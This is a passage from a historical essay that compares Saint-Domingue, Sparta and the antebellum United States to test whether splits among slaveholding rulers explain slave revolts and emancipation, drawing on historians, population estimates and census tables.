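Some free people also helped the insurgents. EHNE lists Catholic priests, free people of colour, adventurers who profited from the chaos, and faction leaders who wanted to ruin their opponents. The free people of colour probably mattered most. Geggus judges that the revolt's major breakthroughs in the North came when they joined it and helped the slaves take the mountains beside the plain. Stein, however, writes that the free people of colour of the North bore the brunt of the fighting against the slaves. Both can be right, since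 Stein is describing the central districts and Geggus the mountains at their edge. Individuals also changed sides. A militia leader named Candi first fought the insurgents, then joined them with his men, and in mid-November went over to the royal army.

Stein's and Geggus's accounts of the three provinces suggest that the worst slave revolt did not happen where quarrels among the free were worst. This counts against the view that such quarrels set off slave revolts.

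| Province | Relations among the free, August 1791 to April 1792 | What the enslaved did |
|---|---|---|
| North | One moderate party usually controlled Cap Français; most free people of colour in the central districts sided with the whites | The largest rising, and the only one to last throughout the period |
| West | Almost constant fighting around Port-au-Prince, both among whites and between whites and free people of colour | Fought mostly at their masters' command, with a few short risings |
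| South | Bitter war between poorer whites and free people of colour | Fought for both sides; some broke away, with heavy damage in one area |

The comparison is imperfect because the North had the largest concentration of slaves on large sugar estates, which made it easier for them to organise, and because soldiers occupied in Port-au-Prince could not defend Cap Français. Still, it suggests that local quarrels better explain why the revolt was not crushed than why it broke out.

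In the West and South, divisions among the masters weakened their rule mainly because rival factions competed for slaves' support. At first the masters armed slaves and gave them orders rather than offering freedom, but they soon lost control over whom the slaves fought. On the plain outside Port-au-Prince, in the autumn of 1791, free people of colour and some slaves fought the whites. The two free groups then made peace and sent the slaves back to work. Within weeks, white planters and planters of colour were using their slaves against the Patriots of the town, who also armed slaves. In March 1792 the slaves of the plain rose, apparently in support of the free people of colour, but in January 1793 they massacred the free people of colour and spared the whites.

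### The evidence for royalist complicity

Some people at the time claimed that royalists had planned the August rising to frighten the colonists back into obedience to the king, and had then lost control of it.

EHNE refers to numerous accounts of royalists encouraging the revolt and manipulating its leaders afterwards. Geggus is more guarded and discusses the plot only on the condition that "the story is true". Jean-Philippe Garran-Coulon, who wrote the French legislature's long report on the colony in the 1790s, blamed white prejudice for the obsession with finding outside causes. The accusations prove little, because each party had an interest in blaming the other for the disaster. Royalists, for their part, accused Patriots of stirring up the slaves with speeches about liberty. The insurgents did profess loyalty to the king and the Church, but rebels could gain by claiming a distant king's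 support whether they had it or not. Slaves elsewhere in the Caribbean claimed such support when they rose on rumours of a royal decree.

One version of the theory concerns Toussaint Louverture, a freed slave who joined the insurgents in the autumn of 1791 and later ruled the colony. A biographer has suggested that white planters who knew him through the Freemasons helped him organise the rising. The evidence is a pattern of dots in his signature that looks like a Masonic sign. The historian John Garrigus studied about 300 men who used such signatures in the 1780s and early 1790s and found little or no evidence that they were Masons. Philippe Girard, whom Garrigus names as the latest historian to argue that Toussaint took part in a royalist plot, also calls the Masonic evidence thin.

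Some royalists therefore probably tried to exploit the revolt once it had begun, but the claim that they planned it remains unproven. The argument that division helped the revolt to spread does not depend on that claim.

### What the insurgents brought themselves

White quarrels do not explain how the insurgents organised or fought. Most of their leaders were coachmen, plantation foremen and craftsmen, who could move about and knew of the whites' disputes. Vodou meetings linked people on different estates, and Geggus thinks that a plantation's slave-drivers usually decided whether it would join. Many plantations did not join. On the Bréda estates, where Toussaint had been a slave, only 21 of the 317 other slaves left for the rebel camp.

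A great many of the insurgents had also been soldiers. In the three years before the revolution, 88,000 captives reached the colony from Africa, often from regions at war. Gliech says that those from the Congo, at least, knew European weapons well. The insurgents' generals chose targets sensibly. Nicolai von Eggers describes in *Jeannot and the Haitian Revolution* how the commander Jeannot took Grande-Rivière on 27 August, linking the plain to the mountains, and Dondon on 10 September, securing supplies from the Spanish side.

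The insurgents were also divided, but their revolt survived. On 1 November 1791 Jean-François Papillon had a rival commander, Jeannot, shot. The usual explanation is Jeannot's cruelty to prisoners. Von Eggers suspects that they disagreed over strategy, with Jeannot wanting freedom for everyone and Jean-François willing to settle for less, but admits that much of his evidence is circumstantial. Later that month Jean-François and his ally Georges Biassou offered the French peace in return for freedom for the leaders and an amnesty for the rest. According to EHNE, the terms included an end to whipping and freedom for 50 leaders and 400 officers.

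The colonists refused. Geggus calls this foolish because the insurgents were anxious to settle before troops arrived from France. If he is right, the masters missed their best chance to save slavery because they were stubborn, and greater unity might only have made them refuse more firmly.

### The free population reunites, 1792

After losing a battle near Port-au-Prince on 2 September 1791, whites there signed an agreement accepting equality with the free people of colour, but the *petits blancs* regained control and broke it in October. Representatives of fourteen western parishes signed a second treaty on 23 October. It collapsed on 21 November, when the radicals retook the town, and by the next day Port-au-Prince was burning. Meanwhile, Paris had withdrawn the decree of 15 May, probably without knowing that the slaves had risen, since news took about two months to cross the Atlantic.

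Paris reversed itself again with a law of 4 April 1792 that gave every free man of colour the same rights as a white man, and three commissioners set out with 6,000 troops to enforce it. By early summer, when the law became known, white and coloured property-owners had formed an uneasy front, and most of the slaves elsewhere in the colony went back to work after negotiating better conditions. From November General Laveaux's troops retook the main insurgent positions in the North. In January 1793 whites and loyal blacks captured the Platons, a rebel stronghold in the southern hills. Geggus writes that the slave insurrection, once separated from the war among the free, "assumed manageable proportions".

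This is the strongest support for the unity claim in this case, because the revolt weakened when the split closed. The fresh soldiers explain some of the improvement in the North, but they cannot explain the return to work in the summer because they did not arrive until September. Even after the recovery, the insurgents still had armed and experienced men in the field, and the white population was shrinking. Murgueitio Manrique, in *Los propietarios blancos de Saint Domingue, de habitants a émigrés*, traces the flight of planter families to the Spanish side of the island, which began before the rising and grew after it.

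### Bidding for an army, 1793 to 1794

The leading commissioners, Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, had come to enforce equality among free men and at first promised to preserve slavery. They deported royalist officers in October 1792 and radical separatists in December, dissolved the Colonial Assembly and imposed heavy taxes. Whites of every opinion began to combine against them, which left the commissioners to rely on the free people of colour and a dwindling number of French soldiers. Most local whites now opposed the government that was supposed to protect them, so the outside guarantee was failing.

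France went to war with Britain in February 1793 and with Spain in March. Spain paid and armed the insurgents, who were former slaves. Planters asked the British in Jamaica to land troops, so the war between empires also divided the colony's rulers.

In May a new governor, François-Thomas Galbaud, who owned property in the colony, arrived. He and the commissioners disputed who was in charge, and the commissioners dismissed him and put him on a ship in the harbour of Cap Français. On 20 June he landed at the head of sailors and of colonists whom the commissioners were deporting. Close to defeat, the commissioners offered freedom to slaves who would fight for the Republic, and thousands of insurgents came down from the hills. Galbaud's side fled to the ships. Most of the town burned, and thousands of refugees sailed for the United States.

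Sonthonax widened the offer on 29 August by freeing all the slaves in the North, and Polverel extended emancipation to the other provinces that autumn. Stein calls Sonthonax's decision a last-ditch effort to keep the colony both French and revolutionary. The first British troops landed in September, and planters were soon fighting beside them against the French. On 4 February 1794 the National Convention in Paris abolished slavery throughout the French colonies, and a few months later Toussaint left the Spanish and brought his troops over to the French side.

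Bidding worked here much as in the invented example. When the commissioners were about to lose, they offered freedom to men who would fight for them, and within ten weeks they extended the offer to everyone in the province. But they could make the offer only because the insurgents had built an army that could accept it. Florence Gauthier, in *La Révolution de Saint-Domingue ou la conquête de l'égalité de l'épiderme (1789-1804)*, credits the insurrection with bringing about abolition in the colony and then winning the Convention's support. If the field hands had been unarmed and scattered, the winner of the fight between Sonthonax and Galbaud might well have kept slavery.

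The masters split before the rising of 1791, which fits the claim that unity failed first. But the split that ended slavery came in June 1793, when the enslaved had been under arms for almost two years. Geggus insists that the colony had "by no means disintegrated" at the start of 1793, so a united government might still have contained the rebels. He also thinks that faster and more determined action by the British could have produced a radically different result.

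### A united army loses, 1802 to 1803

Toussaint drove out the British in 1798 and defeated a rival general, André Rigaud, in a civil war that ended in 1800. Slavery did not return during that war, although the new rulers were as divided as the old ones had been. Toussaint put former slaves back to work on the plantations and encouraged royalist planters to come home. In July 1801 he proclaimed a constitution that made him governor for life (Sudhir Hazareesingh, 2022).

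Napoleon Bonaparte, who now ruled France, answered with a large army under the single command of his brother-in-law, General Charles Leclerc. It landed in February 1802. The factions of 1791 had gone, and the surviving planters mostly welcomed the troops. By May the main black generals had submitted, and some of them then served Leclerc against their former comrades. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Toussaint's companion through the wars of the 1790s, helped the French capture him, according to *How Toussaint de Breda Became Opening*, a Stanford Humanities Center review of Girard's biography.

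The French were now united and the black leadership divided, the reverse of the position in 1791. If unity had still decided the outcome, France should have won, and for a few months it seemed to be winning. Then news came that the French had restored slavery in Guadeloupe. Ordinary cultivators were already resisting Leclerc's attempt to collect their muskets, and in October 1802 Dessalines and other black and coloured officers turned against the French. War with Britain resumed in May 1803 and cut off French reinforcements. The French surrendered Cap Français that November.

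The defections of October 1802 are more naturally explained by a united ruling group's reliance on soldiers whose interests were opposed to its own than by a new split among the rulers. The black officers who defected had commanded French troops, but the restoration of slavery would have threatened their own freedom and their families', so they had little in common with the planters. A defender of the unity claim could still call the defections a split, but that would mean counting the officers as rulers because they changed sides.

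The worked example helps show why restored unity came too late. In 1789 the enslaved had few weapons, and *R*, the number of guards needed, was small enough for the planters to supply. By 1802 much of the population had muskets and about ten years' experience of war, so *R* was many times larger. If *R* is greater than *N*, the number of armed rulers, there are too few guards even if no faction breaks away.

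Yellow fever was also reducing *N*. Soldiers fresh from Europe had no immunity, while people who had grown up in the Caribbean or West Africa had often survived the disease as children. It contributed to very heavy losses among the British troops between 1793 and 1798. Most of the soldiers France sent in 1802 and 1803 died, more from disease than in battle, and Leclerc himself died of yellow fever in November 1802.

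Fever and resistance are hard to separate as causes of the French defeat, because each made the other worse. Leclerc had hoped to finish before the summer, when the disease spreads fastest. If the population had given up its weapons in the spring, he could have moved many of his men to healthier ground or sent them home. The fighting kept them in the field through the worst months. Their deaths made him depend more on black and coloured troops, just as those troops were learning what he had come to do. A healthy French army of the same size might have held the ports and perhaps the plains, but it would still have had to force several hundred thousand people back into slavery after nearly nine years of freedom.

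## Sparta: a shrinking citizen body and the loss of Messenia

The Spartiates, the full citizens of Sparta, fought no known civil war in the century before they lost most of their slaves, the helots, whereas the planters of Saint-Domingue fought each other for years before they lost theirs. In 370/369 BC a Theban army invaded Laconia, the country around Sparta, and freed Messenia, a region west of the Taygetus mountains that the Spartans had conquered some three centuries earlier. Sparta lost a third of its territory, more than half of its farmland and most of its helots, according to Nigel Kennell's *Agreste genus*. By then it had about 1,000 adult male citizens, down from 8,000 or more.

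### How many helots there were

No ancient author counted the helots. Susan Alcock's *Researching the Helots* compares them to a Rorschach test because the evidence is so thin that scholars tend to read their own assumptions into it. Walter Scheidel's *Helot Numbers* instead calculates how many people the land could have fed in the early fifth century BC, when Sparta was at its height.

Scheidel estimated the number of helots from the amount of barley the Spartiates' estates could produce. He took an earlier estimate that the estates covered 115,000 to 145,000 hectares, and assumed that half of this lay fallow each year. He set low and high figures for the harvest, then deducted seed, spoilage and the Spartiates' own share. He reckoned that the Spartiates numbered about 30,000 with their families, since there were 8,000 to 9,000 adult men. He then divided the remaining barley by what one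 helot needed, which was 193 to 241 kilograms a year for a diet of 2,000 to 2,500 calories a day, 70% of it from barley.

| Step | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Land under crops each year | 57,500 ha | 72,500 ha |
| Barley harvested per hectare | 650 kg | 900 kg |
| Barley left after seed and spoilage | 28.0 million kg | 48.9 million kg |
| Spartiates' share | 11.3 million kg | 6.7 million kg |
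| Left for the helots | 16.7 million kg | 42.2 million kg |
| Needed per helot | 241 kg | 193 kg |
| Number of helots | about 69,000 | about 219,000 |

The highest result is three times the lowest, although Scheidel varied only four quantities. He considers all his results probable maximums, because the Spartiates may have traded away some barley and some of the land may have gone untilled. The results imply roughly two to seven helots for each member of a Spartiate family. Even the top of that range is slightly below the ratio of enslaved to free people in Saint-Domingue. The range also excludes the perioeci, the free inhabitants of the surrounding towns, who fought in Sparta's army but had no vote in Sparta.

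Herodotus wrote that 35,000 helots accompanied the 5,000 Spartiates who fought the Persians at Plataea in 479 BC, seven for each Spartiate. Scheidel's model gives a total of between 17,700 and 55,800 able-bodied helot men, with an average of about 30,000, which is fewer than Herodotus says were at the battle. Scheidel finds Herodotus's number possible but implausible, because it would require very good harvests and low food consumption by everyone. He mentions the historian Peter Hunt's suggestion that Herodotus based the figure of seven helots per Spartiate on the depth of the battle line.

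Thomas Figueira, who relies more on the ancient texts, estimates that there were at most seven helots to each Spartiate. A 2005 review of *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia*, the collection in which both studies appeared, finds his case compelling and criticizes Scheidel for discarding too much ancient testimony. Both methods give a smaller helot population than historians used to assume.

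### The revolt of the 460s and the fear of another

In 464 BC an earthquake killed many Spartiates. The helots of Messenia revolted, presumably to take advantage of the damage, and made Mount Ithome their stronghold. Bret Devereaux's *Collections: This. Isn't. Sparta. Part IV* notes that the revolt disrupted the estates in Messenia for several years and that many of the rebels eventually found refuge in Athens. The Spartans won with outside help. Xenophon's *Hellenica* reports that nearly a century later, Spartan envoys reminded the Athenians how eagerly Athens had once helped Sparta against the Messenians.

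The earthquake, rather than any quarrel among the Spartiates, opened the way for this revolt. It reduced the number of rulers but left the survivors as ready as ever to act together. The revolt is therefore good evidence against the view that the ruled get their chance only when the rulers divide. It is consistent with the view that united rulers keep control, because the Spartans kept control.

In an article first published in 1985, the historian Paul Cartledge used Genovese's study of slave revolts to explain why the Messenian helots could revolt when chattel slaves elsewhere in Greece did not. Stephen Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, considers the comparison successful. Messenia met several of Genovese's conditions. The masters lived in Sparta, on the far side of a mountain range, and collected a share of the crop. The helots outnumbered them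 and had a mountain to defend. Archaeologists have also found that settlement was more compact in Messenia than in Laconia, which would have made it easier for Messenians to organise and find their own leaders. Genovese also lists a split among the masters, but the Messenians revolted without one.

Historians disagree about how much the Spartans feared another revolt. *Sparta* (Cartledge, 2024) calls the helots "the enemy within". Every year the new ephors, the five magistrates who ran the state, formally declared war on the helots, so that a Spartan who killed one incurred no religious pollution. In 421 BC Sparta swore a treaty of alliance that included a provision in case "the servile class" revolted. Sparta also once invited helots to volunteer for the army and then slaughtered 2,000 of them. *Sparta's Self-inflicted Wound* (Darnton, 2023) dates this massacre to 425 BC.

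Richard Talbert, A. Roobaert and Michael Whitby have questioned whether the Spartans were so afraid. Spartan commanders took thousands of helots on campaign and armed some of them, which would have been reckless if most helots were waiting to kill their masters. Alcock adds that the lower population estimates make the helot "menace" look somewhat smaller, though the masters were still outnumbered. The yearly declaration of war could also have survived as a ritual after the fear behind it had faded. The treaty is harder to reconcile with their view, because admitting such a weakness to another state was embarrassing and the Spartans would hardly have done it out of tradition.

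On Cartledge's view, fear of the helots gave the Spartiates a strong reason to stay united. If the doubters are right, the Spartiates needed fewer men to control the helots than he supposes, and a quarrel among themselves might have done little harm.

### How citizens lost their status

Aristotle wrote that the number of citizens fell below 1,000 in a country that could support 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 infantry. Scheidel distrusts the figure of 30,000, because Greek authors used it as a conventional large number, but nobody doubts that the fall was steep. If the number of helots stayed within Scheidel's range, a citizen body of 1,000 men and their families, perhaps 3,500 people, would have faced between twenty and sixty helots each.

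Aristotle's explanation comes from a part of the *Politics* (around 1270a) that the Ancient History Sourcebook reprints as *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution, c. 340 BCE*. It starts with the common messes, which were dining groups of about fifteen men. Every Spartiate had to belong to one and supply it with a fixed amount of food. A man who could not supply his share lost his rights as a citizen.

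Every man owed the same dues, but estates changed size with each generation. Hodkinson puts the average estate at 20 hectares. If a man needed 12 hectares to meet his dues (an invented figure), two sons who split a 20-hectare estate would inherit 10 each and both drop out of the citizen body, while two who split 60 hectares would inherit 30 each and remain secure as citizens. Aristotle saw that the state made this worse by rewarding fathers of three or four sons, since more sons meant smaller shares.

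Meanwhile the large estates grew. Spartans disapproved of selling land, but the law let owners give it away or bequeath it to anyone. Rich families married each other, and Aristotle claims that women held nearly two fifths of the country through inheritances and dowries. He also blames women's influence for many other problems. Devereaux rejects this as misogyny and points out that a few families would have accumulated most of the land even if only men had inherited it. He puts more weight on how closed the system was. In other Greek cities a successful potter or tanner could buy a farm, but a Spartiate could not take up a trade, so a family that fell out of the citizen class could not earn its way back.

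The earthquake probably sped this up. Whole households died, and their land passed to relatives who already had some. Other Spartiates kept their land but lost the helots who worked it, and could no longer pay their mess dues. Darnton stresses a later change, in 404 BC, when Sparta relaxed its rules on foreign money and gifts of land just as wealth arrived from its victory over Athens. That may have sped up the decline, but it came too late to have started it.

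This was exclusion rather than a split, because the remaining citizens did not use force against those who lost their citizenship. It also differs from losses by death or emigration, many of which the earthquake and the wars caused, because a man who has lost his citizenship can still attack the regime. He lives nearby, often has military training, and may want revenge.

Losses from exclusion were also easier to reverse than losses from death. Aristotle noted that Cretan cities paid for the common meals out of public land and tribute, so poverty excluded no one from them. According to tradition, Sparta's early kings had even given citizenship to foreigners. In the fifth and fourth centuries, Sparta instead freed helots to make up the numbers in its army. Xenophon reports that the force Sparta planned to send to Asia in 396 BC included thirty Spartiates and 2,000 freed helots.

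### Cinadon's conspiracy

Sparta had two kings at a time. When one of them, Agis, died in about 400 BC, the throne was disputed between his brother Agesilaus and Leotychides, a young man who claimed to be Agis's son. They argued over who Leotychides' father was, and over whether an oracle warning Sparta against a "lame kingship" applied to Agesilaus, who had a limp. The city chose Agesilaus, and Xenophon mentions no violence. Aristotle reports a general belief that quarrels between the kings helped to preserve the state.

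Less than a year into the new reign, an informer told the ephors of a plot. Its leader was Cinadon, a strong and brave young man who was not a full citizen. Darnton takes him for one of the "inferiors", men who could not afford their mess dues. Cinadon had led the informer to the edge of the market and told him to count the Spartiates. He counted a king, the ephors, the elders and about forty others. Cinadon told him that these men were his enemies and that the other people there, more than 4,000, were his allies. He said that on each country estate the informer would find one enemy, the master, and many allies.

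The market count is weak evidence for the makeup of the population, because Spartiates did not trade for a living and the figures passed from Cinadon to an informer to Xenophon. But the scene illustrates his plan well. Cinadon expected support from helots, freed helots, perioeci and "inferiors", and claimed that none of them could hide that they would gladly eat the Spartiates raw. Those in the army already had weapons, and the rest could use the knives, axes and sickles on sale in the iron market.

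If the plot had worked, the excluded men would have led the helots in a civil war against the remaining citizens. The ephors stopped it before anyone rose. They consulted some of the elders one by one instead of calling a meeting, then sent Cinadon to the town of Aulon to arrest some people there. He had done such jobs for them before and suspected nothing. The young guards who went with him had secret orders to arrest him, and a regiment of cavalry followed in support. The guards got the names of his accomplices from him and sent a horseman back with the list. The ephors seized the accomplices before they knew that anyone had betrayed them. When asked why he had done it, Cinadon said he wished "to be inferior to no one" in Sparta.

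Cinadon had counted everyone who hated the Spartiates, though not all of them would necessarily fight. By his own account, only a few people knew about the plot. The 4,000 in the market could not know that he considered them allies, and none of them could rely on the others. Telling more people would have helped, but it would also have increased the number who might inform.

No quarrel among the Spartiates prompted the rest of the population to rise or occupied the men who hunted the plotters. No faction was seeking the helots' help either. An offer of freedom might have been legally difficult anyway, since Cartledge maintains that only the state could free helots, though David Lewis has argued that individual Spartiates owned them. Cinadon's stated aim was equal rank for himself, and Xenophon does not record what, if anything, Cinadon meant to do for the helots.

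The plot's failure fits the unity claim, since a tiny ruling group that acted together survived. But it is only modest evidence, because the informer came forward before the conspirators had tested anyone's loyalty, and nobody can tell how many of the 4,000 would have joined a rising once it had begun.

### Leuctra and the invasion of Laconia

In 371 BC the Thebans defeated a Spartan army of about ten thousand men at Leuctra, in central Greece. Only 700 of them were Spartiates, or full citizens, according to Darnton, and 400 of those died. If Sparta had 1,000 citizens in all, it lost two fifths of them in one day, whereas the same deaths among 8,000 citizens would have been one in twenty. Aristotle concluded that the city "sank under a single defeat", and that lack of men had ruined it.

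The next year the Thebans came to the Peloponnese to help the Arcadians, Sparta's neighbours to the north. At first they did not want to go any further, because Laconia was said to be very hard to enter and they expected the Spartans to fight best on their own soil. According to Xenophon, they changed their minds when people from the border town of Caryae told them how short of men Sparta was and offered to guide them. Some perioeci also promised to revolt as soon as the Thebans appeared, and said that others were already refusing Spartan orders to mobilise.

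The Thebans then marched in, burning and looting. Sparta had no walls, and the few Spartiates stood guard at intervals around the city. The authorities promised freedom to any helot who would fight for them, and more than 6,000 volunteered. This frightened the Spartiates, who relaxed only when their mercenaries proved loyal and troops arrived from Corinth and other allied cities. The Thebans turned away from the city and moved south to attack the Spartan dockyards at Gytheium, with some of the perioeci now fighting on their side.

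The Theban general Epaminondas's first two invasions of the Peloponnese led to the liberation of Messenia and the foundation of its new capital, Messene, as Westlake (1975) notes in *Xenophon and Epaminondas*. The Messenians stayed free, and this was the campaign's worst result for Sparta, but Xenophon, who admired Sparta, leaves the liberation out of his account.

The Spartans' offer to the helots was much like the Dutch offer to the Rangers in Surinam, and no rival faction made them a better one. Many helots did go over to the Thebans, and Kennell thinks most of them must have come from Laconia. He describes a general revolt there that either died down or was put down. Nobody knows what became of the 6,000 volunteers.

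### Invasion or decline

The Messenians fought for years in the 460s without winning their freedom, and did not win it until a foreign army invaded. Aristotle wrote that Cretan cities at war with each other never allied with one another's rebellious serfs, because they all had serfs of their own. Sparta's neighbours, however, were its enemies and were willing to support rebellious helots. On this evidence, invasion was the immediate cause of the loss of Messenia, and without it the Messenians would probably have remained helots for much longer.

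But the shortage of citizens was one of the reasons the Thebans dared to invade Laconia, and it left the Spartans with too few men to both guard their own city and hold Messenia. A Sparta with 8,000 citizens might still have lost at Leuctra, because the Thebans fought well and the allies were tired of Sparta. But it would have had a much better chance of keeping its territory or winning it back afterwards. Sparta was therefore limited by its number of reliable fighters, which had been falling for a century while its citizens stayed united.

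The perioeci were free and fought for Sparta, so a defender of the unity claim could count them as part of the ruling group. Sparta's rulers would then have split in 370 BC, when one part of them called in a foreign power against the other. But the perioeci had no say in how the Spartiates ruled. Even if they are counted, their desertion supports the claim less than it seems to, because it came after Leuctra, when Sparta was already losing, and was at least partly a result of Sparta's weakness. It still did damage, because the Thebans might otherwise have gone home.

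There are also signs of trouble among the citizens. The military history site Weapons and Warfare, citing Plutarch, describes two conspiracies in Sparta during the invasion, one among perioeci and "inferiors" and a more worrying one among full Spartiates. Agesilaus suppressed both and had the Spartiate plotters killed without trial. Plutarch wrote more than four centuries later. Even if he is right, the plots came after the defeat and failed within days or weeks.

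### Helotage in Laconia after 369 BC

The helots of Laconia remained under Spartan rule for centuries more. Kennell suggests that, unlike the Messenians, they had no identity of their own to set them apart from their masters. They also lived much closer to Sparta, which must have mattered.

Land ownership became still more concentrated, and by the middle of the third century BC perhaps only a hundred rich families owned land. Serious fighting now began among the Spartans themselves. In 272 BC a Spartan pretender, Cleonymus, marched on the city with the army of King Pyrrhus of Epirus, and Cleonymus's friends and helots decorated his house to welcome Pyrrhus to dinner. In 227 BC King Cleomenes III seized power from the ephors by force, exiled opponents and divided the land among a larger body of citizens, recruiting the new ones from perioeci and mercenaries rather than helots. He did not free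 helots until a Macedonian army threatened him in 223/2, when he sold freedom to 6,000 of them for five minas of silver each and armed 2,000 of those he had freed.

Cleomenes lost the war and fled to Egypt, and his supporters and their enemies spent the next decade exiling and massacring one another. Helotage survived all of these splits, including one that had brought a foreign army to the city, and Kennell finds no report of a helot revolt during the killings that followed Cleomenes' defeat. This is evidence against the claim that divided rulers lose control of the people they hold down. The lack of reports is weak evidence by itself, since Kennell knows of fewer than ten ancient references to helots in this whole period and a small revolt could have left no trace. A revolt that ended helotage would more likely have been recorded, and the geographer Strabo wrote that helotage lasted almost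 until the Romans took over.

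## The United States: sectional conflict and the end of the federal guarantee

Unlike the Spartiates and the planters of Saint-Domingue, slaveholders in the American South lived among a free majority. In the eleven states that formed the Confederacy in 1861, 3.5 million of the 9.1 million inhabitants were enslaved, according to The History Guy's *Civil War*, so free people outnumbered them by about eight to five. In the United States as a whole, about one person in eight was enslaved.

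The 1860 census figures in the table come from Civil War in the East, a history site. The share of free families that owned slaves comes from Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States*.

| State | Enslaved | Total population | Enslaved share | Free families owning slaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 402,406 | 703,708 | 57% | 46% |
| Mississippi | 436,631 | 791,305 | 55% | 49% |
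| Louisiana | 331,726 | 708,002 | 47% | 29% |
| Alabama | 435,080 | 964,201 | 45% | 35% |
| Georgia | 462,198 | 1,057,286 | 44% | 37% |
| North Carolina | 331,059 | 992,622 | 33% | 28% |
| Virginia | 490,865 | 1,596,318 | 31% | 26% |

Enslaved people were a majority only in South Carolina and Mississippi, and a small one. But The Society Pages describes a map of the 1860 census on which they made up more than 80% of the population in cotton counties along the Mississippi River and in Beaufort County, on the South Carolina coast. Planters there were as outnumbered as some in the Caribbean, but they could call for help from white farmers in nearby counties who had few slaves to guard.

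Slaveholders were a minority even among whites. Biel (1939), in *Class Conflicts in the South 1850-1860*, counts 384,000 of them among more than eight million whites in the slave states, and fewer than 200,000 who owned ten or more people. He estimates that about one white in four had any connection with slaveholding, directly or through others. That is about two million people, compared with nearly four million enslaved. Slaveholders needed the other six million whites to serve in the militia and slave patrols, or at least not to side with the enslaved.

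### What the Union supplied

Slaveholders also had the federal government's support. Under the Constitution it had to protect the states against "domestic violence", which included slave revolts. In 1811 federal troops marched against rebels in Louisiana, though the militia had restored order before they arrived. In 1831 the army sent soldiers from Fort Monroe, on the Virginia coast, against Nat Turner's revolt. In 1859 US marines captured John Brown, an abolitionist who had seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, hoping to start a slave rising. The army seldom had to fight, but masters and slaves both knew it could be called in.

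The federal guarantee was outside protection, like the French troops who saved the Danes on St John, but slaveholders helped run the government that provided it. The Constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population in allocating House seats and electoral votes, which gave slave states more weight than their free populations alone would have. Eight of the first twelve presidents owned slaves while in office.

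The law on fugitives was the other part of the guarantee. The historian James Oakes explains in *The Politics of Fugitive Slaves* why slaveholders needed it. Slavery had been legal in all thirteen colonies, so an owner could recapture a runaway in any of them. By 1787 New England and Pennsylvania were abolishing slavery, and a runaway might reach a state where the law presumed everyone to be free. The Constitution therefore required free states to give fugitives up, and a law of 1793 let owners go there to claim them.

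The federal guarantee that owners could recover fugitives depended on northerners who gained little from it. A garrison could put down a revolt without local support, but an owner looking for one man in Boston needed constables, jailers, judges and jurors to cooperate. Many northerners cooperated for decades, out of respect for the Constitution or indifference to the fugitives.

### Fugitives and the northern states

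In 1788 Pennsylvania passed the first of dozens of personal liberty laws, which northern states used to protect Black residents against wrongful capture. In 1842 the Supreme Court ruled that only the federal government had to enforce the fugitive slave clause, and in response northern states withdrew their officials' help. Southerners in Congress then demanded a stronger federal law. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 denied accused fugitives a jury trial and could compel ordinary citizens to help capture them. Oakes notes that northern congressmen voted against it by two to one, but it passed because almost every southerner and a minority of northerners supported it.

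The Act made northerners angrier without making owners much more secure. In June 1853 Pleasant Ellington, a Missouri slaveholder, went to Indianapolis to claim John Freeman, saying he was a man named Sam who had escaped in 1836. Wingert (2023) points out in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* that the new law gave Ellington reason to expect to finish within hours. Freeman's lawyers kept the case going for weeks and proved he was not Sam. Elsewhere crowds rescued prisoners from federal marshals. In 1851 armed Black men and women at Christiana, Pennsylvania, killed a Maryland slaveholder who had come for his fugitives. When the government returned Anthony Burns to slavery from Boston in 1854, 50,000 people lined the streets in protest.

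Oakes gives more weight to quieter resistance, such as sheriffs who protected their neighbours and jurors who would not convict anyone for helping a fugitive. Dickinson College's *After 1850* likewise credits lawyers and politicians with much of the success in thwarting recapture.

Few enslaved people escaped. The census recorded 1,011 successful escapes in 1850 and 803 in 1860. Biel thinks these figures are too low, but the higher estimate he quotes is only about 2,000 a year, or one enslaved person in two thousand. The planters of the Deep South, far from any free state, lost hardly anyone. They still cared about the fugitive slave law, partly because owners in states such as Maryland could sell the people they enslaved or lose interest in slavery if escape became too easy, and partly because its enforcement showed whether the North would keep its side of the constitutional bargain.

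By 1860 many slaveholders had concluded that the federal government would not keep protecting slavery. That November Abraham Lincoln won the presidency for the Republicans, a northern party formed in the 1850s to keep slavery out of the western territories. South Carolina seceded in December. In its declaration of causes, the state listed northern states whose laws obstructed the return of fugitive slaves, and predicted that the federal government would become the slave states' enemy once Lincoln took office. Stephen Hale, whom Alabama sent to persuade Kentucky to secede, called the Fugitive Slave Act "almost a dead letter".

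Yet secession could only make escape easier. Lincoln had warned in 1859 that states which left the Union would lose their right to have fugitives returned, and he repeated the warning when he took office in March 1861. He still accepted that the Constitution required that fugitives be returned, though he wanted legal safeguards for the accused. The guarantee had therefore weakened but not ended when the seceding states gave it up. Their leaders must have thought staying was more dangerous, and one danger they described was a split among southern whites.

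### Slaveholders' doubts about other whites

In 1857 Hinton Rowan Helper, a white North Carolinian, published *The Impending Crisis of the South*. He compared the wealth of free and slave states, county by county and crop by crop, and argued that slavery kept white people who owned no slaves poor. He urged them to combine, vote the slaveholders out of office and abolish slavery. Helper had little sympathy for the enslaved and wanted to send them out of the country after freeing them. That made his book more threatening in one respect, because a white farmer could accept the book's argument without giving up his racial prejudice. Republicans circulated a shortened version before the 1860 election, and southern authorities suppressed it.

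A public letter supporting secession, written by Governor Joseph Brown of Georgia in December 1860, shows how slaveholders thought such a movement might begin. Brown wrote that Lincoln would appoint postmasters, judges and customs officers throughout the South. He expected these men to divide white southerners so badly that the Republicans could run candidates in most southern states by 1864. He warned that even five or ten thousand votes in each state would equal what the abolitionists had once had in the North.

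Slavery looked most likely to end in the border South. Weber State University's *Statistics on Slavery* shows the enslaved share of Maryland's population falling from 32% in 1790 to 13% in 1860, and Delaware's from 15% to less than 2%, while South Carolina's rose from 43% to 57%. According to The New York Review of Books, the historian William Freehling finds that Chesapeake owners were freeing some slaves and moving or selling a larger number to the Deep South. Many of these planters hoped that slavery would fade away without compulsion over a century or so. If enough border states followed Delaware, the remaining slave states would have fewer allies in Congress and free territory on their borders.

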